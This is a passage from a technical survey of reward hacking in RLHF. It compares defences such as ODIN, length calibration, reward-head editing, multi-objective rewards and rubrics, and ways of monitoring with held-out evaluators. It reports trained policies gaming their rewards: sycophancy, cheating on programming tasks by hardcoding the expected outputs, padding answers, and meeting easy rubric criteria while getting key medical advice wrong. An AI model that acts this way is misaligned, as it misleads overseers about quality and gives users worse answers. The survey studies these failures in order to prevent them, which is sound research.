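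ODIN's plain win rate fell by 4 points, while its length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often it would win if answers were equally long, rose by 15 points. The fall could reflect the judge's bias toward long answers, or the shorter answers could have left out something useful. The length adjustment can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats every benefit of length as bias.

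RRM beat ODIN on both win rates, but the two scored almost the same on MT-Bench. RRM's training is meant to remove superficial features without anyone having to name them in advance, so it may have corrected flaws that ODIN left in the quality head. But RRM was also trained on a much larger, augmented dataset, which could account for part of its lead.

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B to compare ODIN with their own method, which fits a curve to the length bias. They report that their method's accuracy differed less than ODIN's between pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. For DPO, they used the reward models to relabel existing pairs, so here too only the ranking of answers to the same prompt mattered.

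### Flattery and cheating under ODIN

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared ODIN with several other defences in three settings, two of which involved exploits other than length. They measured sycophancy in the first, such as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the length of summaries in the second. In the third, the policy could solve a programming task properly or cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the code.

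The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The ensemble used the mean score.

| | Starting policy | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Ensemble | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| Summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 192 |
| Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
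| Rate of cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Programming tasks solved at first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

ODIN prevented three quarters of the length increase that PPO caused. It also limited length better than the ensemble did for each of the three models that Beigi and colleagues tested, as one would expect if all the members of an ensemble favour long answers. ODIN's summaries were still 35% longer than the starting policy's.

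ODIN left much more to exploit outside its target, response length. After training, the policy cheated on 38% of the programming tasks, about ten times as often as before, and was also more sycophantic. InfoRM, which limits how much information a reward model's features can keep about a response, led to longer summaries than ODIN but less sycophancy and cheating, again with all three models.

ODIN was designed to counter length exploitation, so it is surprising that it also reduced the other two exploits. A KL penalty may partly explain this. If the ODIN runs included one, as is usual, they should be compared with the third column of figures, which shrinks ODIN's advantage to about 5 percentage points for both exploits.

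Sycophancy and length may also be related. Beigi and colleagues trained a detector to recognize exploitative responses from the reward model's internal features. When they trained it only on length exploits and used it to lower suspicious rewards, the sycophancy rate fell from 72.4% to 42.1%. Cheating on code had less in common with the other two. Beigi and colleagues' method, which relies on such detectors, beat ODIN in every comparison, but they designed the benchmark around the problem their method addresses.

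### When removing length strengthens another bias

Removing length from the reward can make another exploit weaker or stronger, depending on how the two features are related. Suppose length and some other feature of the starting policy's responses are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$. The reward gives $g_L$ points per unit of length and $g_F$ points per unit of the other feature. The policy that maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ then shifts the average of the other feature by

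$$\frac{g_F+\rho\,g_L}{\beta}.$$

Removing length from the reward sets $g_L$ to zero and leaves $g_F$ unchanged. Suppose $\beta=1$, $g_L=1$ and $g_F=0.5$. If longer responses tend to have more of the other feature, with $\rho=0.5$, the policy's shift in that feature falls from 1 to 0.5. If they tend to have less of it, with $\rho=-0.5$, the shift rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second case, the reward model already favoured the other feature, but the length reward cancelled the effect on the policy until developers removed it.

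Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and have demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With it, responses became shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and gave more wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers.

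The experiment didn't include ODIN, and the effect could be weaker with it. A large length penalty reduces the reward for every added word, including words that express doubt, whereas ODIN only tries to stop rewarding length. But the tests in *ODIN* could easily have missed the effect, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and two of their four benchmarks, MMLU and the version of TruthfulQA they used, are multiple-choice. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU stayed the same while the free-form answers got worse.

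## What other ways are there to split a reward into parts?

ODIN needs a token count for every training response, and it removes only length bias. Other methods correct the scores of a trained reward model, edit its output layer, or use a second model to capture the bias. Some developers keep all the parts and combine them, hoping that several scores will be harder to exploit than one.

### A small model that learns the bias

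In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together on the same preferences. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert had 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate and random noise in its input, which obscured the meaning of the text. The bias-only expert should therefore learn crude patterns, such as the tendency of longer answers to win, and the main expert should learn the rest, without length labels.

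The technique, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' predictions. Suppose the main expert gives one response a lead of $a$ points and the bias-only expert gives it a lead of $b$ points. In the standard form of the technique, the combined probability that this response wins is

$$\frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)+\sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = \sigma(a+b),$$

so the leads add up, as the scores of ODIN's two heads do. (Shen and colleagues print a product of scores, not of probabilities.)

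Each comparison changes the main expert in proportion to the probability that the two experts together gave to the answer annotators rejected. Suppose the main expert scores both answers equally and the bias-only expert scores the longer one 2 points higher. That probability is then 0.12 if annotators chose the longer answer and 0.88 if they chose the shorter one. Without the bias-only expert, it would be 0.5 in both cases. The main expert therefore learns mostly from comparisons in which annotators chose the shorter answer. Developers then discard the bias-only expert and train the policy with the main one.

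In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, ordinary PPO lengthened the average answer from 513 to 689 characters, while PPO with the main expert lengthened it to 586, a little under half as much. Human raters gave the main-expert policy a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary PPO policy, counting ties as half, though they compared only a limited number of samples. The rank correlation between reward and length fell for all three models tested, from a range of 0.18 to 0.39 to a range of 0.14 to 0.24.

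The bias-only expert seems to have learned much more than length. In tests with BLOOMZ models, it agreed with the annotators on about 66.7% of comparisons, almost as often as the main expert (67.1% to 67.5%). On the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, choosing the longer response was right only 56% to 63% of the time. The loss doesn't determine which expert learns about length. The split depends on model size, learning rate and noise, which apparently didn't limit the small model to crude patterns.

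The main expert also rewarded some of the same things as the discarded bias-only expert. Shen and colleagues trained a policy on the bias-only expert alone and scored its answers with five reward models. On one of the two prompt sets, four of the five, including both debiased ones, gave these answers higher scores than those of the policy trained on the main expert. The fifth, based on GPT-J, scored them lower than even the starting policy's answers. Some of the extra reward may have been deserved, since the bias-only expert had also learned about quality. But the low score from the GPT-J model suggests that debiasing left an exploit.

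### Subtracting length from finished scores

A developer who already has a reward model can correct its scores without retraining it. The simplest correction fits a straight line to scores and lengths, then subtracts it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\,L.$$

This needs scored responses and their lengths, but no preferences. The covariance of the corrected score with length is $\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)-\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)=0$, so the two are uncorrelated on the responses used for the fit.

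The coefficient equals the correlation times the spread of the scores divided by the spread of the lengths. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the correlation is 0.45, about what Chen and colleagues measured for their ordinary reward model. The coefficient is then

$$0.45\times\frac{1}{100}=0.0045 \text{ points per token},$$

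and every extra 200 tokens costs a response 0.9 points. If a 300-token answer scores 1.2 and a 500-token answer scores 1.8, the longer one leads by 0.6 before the correction and trails by 0.3 after it. Length accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the scores ($0.45^2\approx0.20$), yet the correction can reverse the order of two answers that differ by more than half a standard deviation.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, replaced the straight line with a smooth curve. Their method estimates the average score $\hat r(L)$ for responses of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length, and subtracts it from each response's score. On RewardBench, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.21. Across 33 reward models, the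 benchmark score rose by an average of 3.1 points when they applied the penalty first and then the curve.

Using the corrected scores instead of the original ones to choose training pairs for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B. The method takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses, and it also works for other measurable features, such as the number of lists and headings.

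Its main assumption is that a response's expected quality doesn't depend on its length. The method therefore counts every link between score and length as bias, even where longer answers are better. Like ODIN, it doesn't correct flaws that nobody has measured.

### Why the coefficient goes stale

The coefficient describes the responses used to fit it, and training changes the responses. Suppose a score is the true quality $q$ plus an undeserved $a$ points per token, so that $r=q+aL$. The fitted coefficient is then

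$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = a + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}.$$

The last term measures whether longer answers in that sample were really better or worse, so it isn't bias. In the worked example, the bias could be 0.006 points per token, while longer answers tend to ramble and lose 0.0015 points of quality per token. The fitted coefficient would then be 0.0045, leaving 0.0015 points per token of undeserved reward. A policy that learns to add 200 harmless tokens gains 0.3 points. Once all its long answers contain harmless padding, longer answers no longer tend to ramble, and a new fit would give 0.006.

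If longer answers in the sample were better than shorter ones, the correction penalizes length too much, and the policy can raise its reward by cutting useful text.

The bias may also have a different slope at lengths that were rare in the sample. If the reward model adds 0.006 points per token above 500 tokens and less below, the old coefficient is too small above 500 tokens. Padding raises the reward most at those lengths, so optimization pushes the policy toward them.

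Refitting the coefficient during training helps only while response lengths vary enough. In the worked example, with 128 responses and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.0008. If the policy's responses converge on similar lengths and the standard deviation falls to 20 tokens, the standard error rises to about 0.004, almost as large as the coefficient.

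Huang and colleagues saw a related problem with the fixed penalty, which was much less effective for ranking language models on AlpacaEval than on RewardBench. They blame differences in reward scale between models and in the length gaps between responses. Their DPO experiments don't test for staleness, because the researchers scored all the responses once, before training.

### Editing the reward head

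*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes unwanted directions from the weight vector $w$ of the reward head, which computes the score $r=w\cdot h$ from the backbone's features $h(x,y)$. The method uses pairs of answers, each with a sound answer and a "hacked" version of similar length and structure that contains one flaw, such as a false claim to authority, a missing reasoning step or a deleted caveat.

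For each type of flaw $k$, the researchers select the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked answer. They average the difference in features, $h_{\text{hacked}}-h_{\text{sound}}$, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction $v_k$. They do this for the three or four types of flaw that the model handles worst, then edit the head:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions. Since $Pv_k=v_k$, the edited head gives

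$$w_{\text{new}}\cdot v_k = (1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v_k.$$

The original value $w\cdot v_k$ is positive because the hacked answer scored higher in every selected pair. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the hacked answers' average lead, and a larger $\alpha$ turns it into a deficit. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each of eight reward models. Their values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited heads penalise these directions instead of ignoring them.

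The edit needs no further training and fewer than 160 example pairs. On new pairs with the targeted flaws, the sound answer won more often for all eight models. The paper gives the average gain as 21.1 percentage points, although the figures in its main table average about 24. Finetuning on the same examples, mixed with general preference data, helped less for every model. On other types of flaw, the average gain was about one point, and three of the models became slightly worse.

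The flaws weren't simply a matter of style. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction by comparing the features of long sound answers with those of short ones, then removed different parts of the hacking directions. On the targeted flaws, the sound answers' win rate fell by 0.8 points when they removed only the style part, rose by 5.3 points when they removed only the rest, and rose by 16.7 points when they removed the whole directions.

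A policy can still exploit flaws that the example pairs don't contain. The feature vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the edit changes the head along only three or four. Because $\alpha$ is above 1, the edit may also create new exploits. If one direction represents deleting caveats, moving the opposite way now raises the reward, and a policy might add unnecessary caveats. Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited models for policy training or best-of-n, so their results don't show how long the protection lasts.

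### Attribute heads and a gate

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores. Each score comes from its own linear head, which predicts the response's rating on an attribute such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. This takes much more supervision than a length count, because each attribute needs its own ratings. The researchers took the ratings from eight datasets and fitted the heads by least squares on the fixed features of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

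Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so a weighted average would have favoured wordy answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each score, then combine the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small network, the gate, produces the weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The gate is trained on preference comparisons. It can give a high weight to safety for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer, and to correctness for a mathematics problem.

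The gate takes only the prompt as input, so a policy can't shift weight towards its strongest attribute by changing its response. Designs that route the response don't have this protection. Fu and Xue warn that if a router keeps sending certain inputs to an expert that relies on superficial patterns, a policy can exploit that expert, but their comparison of merged and unmerged experts gave this only mixed support.

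Gating can also undo the verbosity correction. Suppose one corrected attribute score favours long answers to coding questions and short answers in casual conversation, and these effects cancel so that the score has no overall correlation with verbosity on the reference dataset. If the gate gives this attribute a high weight for coding questions, the final reward favours long answers to them. The values of $\lambda_i$ can also become outdated, as the length coefficient can.

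ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over the same-size model came from difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). The benchmark used fixed pairs of answers, rather than answers from a policy trained to raise the 19 scores.

### Does keeping several parts make hacking harder?

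Because the parts of a split reward measure different things, they should share fewer errors than the members of an ensemble do. But a policy can still raise a weighted sum of the parts by exploiting whichever part is easiest to exploit, just as it can with an ensemble's mean.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied overoptimization with two rewards for dialogue. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other how well it matched the reference's intent. They finetuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and treated an average of other text-quality measures as the true quality of its replies. When they trained policies on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked the proxy point.

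Moskovitz and colleagues then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The highest point on this surface did not match the two proxy points measured separately. They attribute this to correlation between the rewards.

A simple model shows how that can happen. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two rewards, and let the true score be

$$G = a+b-\tfrac12(a^2+b^2),$$

which is highest at $a=b=1$. Now train only on $a$, and suppose that $b$ rises half as fast. The true score along this run is $1.5a-0.625a^2$, which peaks at $a=1.2$. Beyond $a=1$, further increases in $a$ do harm, but the improvement in $b$ hides it for a while. A developer who measures each threshold alone would set both too high. Moskovitz and colleagues didn't vary the correlation itself, so their evidence for its role is indirect, but thresholds that took both rewards into account gave better policies than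 thresholds measured separately.

Their remedy is to train each reward up to its threshold $\theta_i$ and no further. In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting model while hitting every threshold:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]=\theta_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Each reward has a weight $\mu_i$ that training adjusts in proportion to $\theta_i-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]$, the reward's threshold minus its expected value under the policy. The weight rises while the expected reward is below the threshold and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. A surplus on an easy reward therefore can't make up for a shortfall on a hard one.

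This version reached a better final evaluation score than ordinary PPO with fixed weights when both methods had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the final result worse.

The method depends on thresholds that can only be found with the true evaluation measure or something close to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to a single learned reward model and has the same requirement. It sets the threshold by training several policies without a KL penalty, comparing the reward scores with a gold model's, and taking the most cautious value. A constraint also works only on average, so a policy can meet a threshold by exploiting a reward on some prompts and neglecting it on others.

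The mathematical guarantee that Moskovitz and colleagues cite applies, under idealized conditions, to the average of all policies produced during training, not the final policy that a developer would use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the final policy, but that policy could converge to thresholds that were badly chosen.

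### Rubrics and the easy criteria

Rubrics divide a reward into more parts than any of these methods. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the grading model marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad s_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

A reward can also be split into points for meeting separate criteria, but a person or a model has to write suitable criteria for every prompt. No part of the reward is discarded, and a developer can see which criteria a response met. However, a policy that fails the most important criterion can make up the lost points on other criteria.

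*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on such a sum for medical advice raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which assess whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

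The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. They compared the weighted sum with a reward that groups the same criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. They also tested their own method, ProRubric, which rewrites each group and adds a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

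| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice barely lowered the reward, while mentioning an extra item raised it considerably.

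Grouping criteria, so that the policy is rewarded only when all of them hold, changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose three equally weighted criteria hold independently with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a sum, a given increase in any of these probabilities adds the same amount to the expected reward (0.033 for an increase of 0.1), so the policy will improve whichever is easiest. If all three must hold, raising the 0.9 to 1 adds $0.95\times0.2\times0.1=0.019$, while raising the 0.2 to 0.3 adds $0.95\times0.9\times0.1=0.086$, about 4.5 times as much. For yes-or-no scores, requiring all of them is the same as taking the minimum, the cautious rule for ensembles. But if the policy almost never meets the hard criterion, it almost never receives the group's reward and gets little guidance on the other criteria.

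In training, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. ProRubric raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. Even so, the policy made the right decision less often than the untrained model, and shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. The problem also depended on the subject. In creative writing, judges who compared answers without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained policy. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the doctors' criteria, so its errors affect the scores on them.

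Mistakes by the grader add to the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its verdicts with three stronger models. Among the criteria that the grader newly marked as met on medical questions, the share that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

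In about a third of the wrong verdicts, a criterion required two things and the grader passed a response that contained only one. ProRubric has this problem too, because its grader gives a single verdict on a whole group of requirements. A weak grader could pass a response that meets only the easy requirements.

A better grader didn't fix every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained policy when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model without it. The policy had improved mainly in completeness and had become worse in factual correctness, relevance and concision. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that leave out important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding the criterion scores together. Both explanations are probably right, since changing only how the scores were combined recovered some of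 the loss but not most of it.

Newer proposals change the rubric instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights during training in response to the policy's errors, so that the rubric can adapt as the policy produces new kinds of response. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step. If the criteria have equal weights and the number left out is fixed, the average reward over all selections is the same as with the full rubric. An easy criterion then contributes as much to the reward on average as before, so any protection has to come from the randomness.

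## How can one find out that all the scorers are being fooled?

An ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share, and splitting a reward into heads doesn't reveal flaws in the head that developers keep. Finding these errors requires evidence from outside the scorer, usually from a second, held-out evaluator. That evaluator can miss the same errors.

### Choosing a held-out evaluator

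In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, PaLM-2-Large detected more reward hacking than did T5-XXL, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble members. PaLM-2-Large followed a written prompt to compare each answer with one from the starting policy, eight times in each order. The win rates it gave the policies fell as they moved further from the starting policy.

Evaluators are usually judged by their accuracy on test comparisons, but high accuracy doesn't show that an evaluator can detect exploits of the annotators' biases. T5-XXL agreed with the annotators on 79.5% of TL;DR test comparisons, while the 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4%. The test comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so a model that had learned the annotators' biases would do better on them.

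The two evaluators also differed in their pretraining and in how they gave their judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how much the difference in preference data mattered. A developer would do well to change all three.

An evaluator from another model family can still be poor. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate evaluators, one based on Llama-3-8B and the other on Mistral-7B, on GSM8K problems with eight solutions each. The rank correlation between their scores was only 0.42. When at least one solution was correct, the Llama evaluator ranked a correct one first 73% of the time and the Mistral evaluator 66%, compared with 62% for the ensemble they were meant to check.

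Repeated use also makes an evaluator less reliable. A developer who trains 50 policies and keeps the one with the highest evaluator score is running a best-of-50 search against the evaluator, so the winner's score will tend to be too high. Scoring the winner with a second evaluator, kept unused until the end, avoids this.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Monitoring disagreement between ensemble members takes almost no extra work, since their scores are already available. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement shows where an ensemble is wrong. Each member was a separate, fully finetuned copy of the same pretrained model.

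They first tried active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. At each step they drew 16 random comparisons of summaries and revealed the human label for the one the ensemble members disagreed on most, up to 4,096 labels. Over five training seeds, these reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

Active learning can fail for other reasons, for example if all the comparisons are about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving measured errors directly. They trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42.

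If the two rankings are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, 0.36 means that checking the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would find about a quarter of the worst tenth of errors. Checking a random tenth would find about a tenth of them.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. They studied only summarization, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and no policy had been trained against these ensembles. Afrin and Shihab later used disagreement to choose prompts for DPO training. Over three seeds, the resulting policies scored 0.023 higher with a held-out evaluator than policies trained on random prompts, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot is inconclusive.

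Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, relate disagreement to the gap between the training reward and true performance. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, varying how closely each had to stay to its starting model. They then trained each version against the mean of three small reward models and measured true performance as the share of exact answers on GSM8K.

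| Constraint during DPO | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of the members' scores | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| Cumulative gap between reward and true performance | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and the gap rose together, but with three settings this would happen by chance one time in six. Disagreement was also a poor guide to the size of the gap, since it rose by only 3% between the medium and strong settings while the gap more than tripled. The gap measure is doubtful too, because it divides each reward by its starting value. In one run it reached about −3 million, which suggests a starting value close to zero.

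Disagreement among ensemble members is most useful against an exploit that fools only some of them. Sahoo and colleagues say their policies found such exploits, and the growing variance in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs is consistent with this.

Disagreement can also reveal an exploit that every member rewards, if they reward it by different amounts. In the earlier example of five reward models that all reward length, 1,000 extra characters raise the standard deviation of their scores by 1.4 points, which a developer plotting it would notice. If all five rewarded length equally, the standard deviation wouldn't change.

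False alarms from disagreement are also common. Members can disagree about good responses, or their scores for a prompt may differ only by a constant. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt removes that constant. Afrin and Shihab point out that discarding all responses with high disagreement is risky, because it removes the difficult cases and keeps those on which every member is confidently wrong.

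Other alarms use a model's internal features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a policy's hidden states were less similar between hacked and normal responses than within either group. Such an alarm first needs examples of hacking, which Beigi and colleagues get for their detector by training a separate policy to find exploits in the reward model.

### Verifiers and human ratings

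Tasks whose answers a program can check exactly give the clearest warning. A developer whose policy mostly writes open-ended replies can still set aside some mathematics or programming problems and track accuracy on them. Rentschler and Roberts could easily see the collapse in their experiment because they could compare the rising reward with the true answers.

The problems must suit the policy's ability. Afrin and Shihab also tried HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with unit tests, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every task, so the tests couldn't distinguish good selections from bad ones. Accuracy on such problems also reveals little about padding or flattery in other replies.

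For open-ended replies, the best check is new human ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them alongside adversarial prompts and safety tests. Many exploits are easy for people to notice. Liu and colleagues' statistical review of RLHF lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the typical signs.

A few hundred ratings are enough to detect a large decline. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison, so 400 would take about 33 hours. Language-model judges can reduce this work, but Afrin and Shihab cite a 2025 result by Dorner and others showing that a judge no more capable than the policy can replace only a limited share of the true labels.

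New ratings can repeat an old bias if the conditions stay the same. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and others collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and others thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was an easy sign of accuracy. More ratings from the same hurried labellers would probably have approved of the copying. Raters checking for hacking need more time, and preferably different instructions.

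### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Developers often validate an evaluator by correlating its scores with reference ratings across many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

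Landesberg measures the practical value of the scores by how much of the possible gain they capture:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random choice}},$$

with each quality averaged over prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. Most of the variance in both sets of scores (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference) lay between prompts. Some prompts get weak answers from every model, and a judge that gives all of those answers low scores earns a high correlation without knowing which is best. GPT-5 also gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs.

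Across five other judges, the within-prompt correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 and was always lower than the overall correlation. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. Easy test cases hide the problem. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at separating answers of similar quality.

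Asking GPT-5 to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs contained an unhelpful answer, which inflates both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring, so its advantage depends on the task.

Landesberg studied fixed judges and did not train a policy against them. The result is still relevant to monitoring, because an evaluator that can't rank close answers to the same prompt may also miss a gradual decline from one checkpoint to the next.

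### Counting features of the outputs

Simple counts can expose exploits that all the scorers reward. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted list use, length and copying during training alongside the same measures for the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.

If annotators preferred somewhat longer answers, some growth in length reflects that preference. But if a measure such as length moves far outside its values in both the preferred and rejected answers, the reward models are now scoring responses unlike those the annotators judged. Such changes are easy to detect early. If 8% of a sample of 500 answers are lists, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would stand out.

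Knowing what to count is difficult. Eisenstein and colleagues chose their statistics after inspecting outputs by hand. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Few developers would think of counting apologies beforehand, but comparing word frequencies between the starting and current policies would reveal the change. Human raters can then judge whether the change made the answers worse.

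### Why two outside checks are better than one

Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor. Noise in the anchor can be mistaken for error that the scorers share. If the ensemble's mean error is $\bar e$ and the anchor's error is $\eta$, subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble's mean score leaves $\bar e-\eta$, apart from constants. When the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$.

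A second anchor solves this if its error is independent of the first anchor's and of the ensemble's:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\;\bar e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

Each anchor's noise appears in only one of the two differences, so it adds nothing to their covariance. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625.

| Noise variance of each anchor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
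|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with one anchor | 0.621 | 0.871 | 1.121 | 1.626 |
| Estimate with two anchors | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.623 |

In practice, the two anchors may not be independent, and the estimate still misses any error that both share with the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

Their attempt at a guarantee on GSM8K used the same idea. For each of $m$ prompts they took two responses and calculated how much the measured error differed between them, once with each anchor. Calling these differences $\Delta_i^{(1)}$ and $\Delta_i^{(2)}$, the estimate is

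$$\hat v=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}.$$

Taking differences removes the prompt constants. The factor of one half is there because the difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one. A guaranteed upper limit also needs a margin for sampling error. For scores between 0 and 1, and 97.5% confidence, the margin is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}.$$

With Afrin and Shihab's 80 pairs, the margin is 0.61. The guarantee was uninformative because this margin is far above the median estimate of 0.017. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so reducing it to 0.017 would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

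The GSM8K test didn't show whether two noisy anchors work on real data, because one of its anchors was the exact answer, which has no noise to cancel. The pairs also came from a fixed model, and a developer would need new pairs after training had changed the policy.
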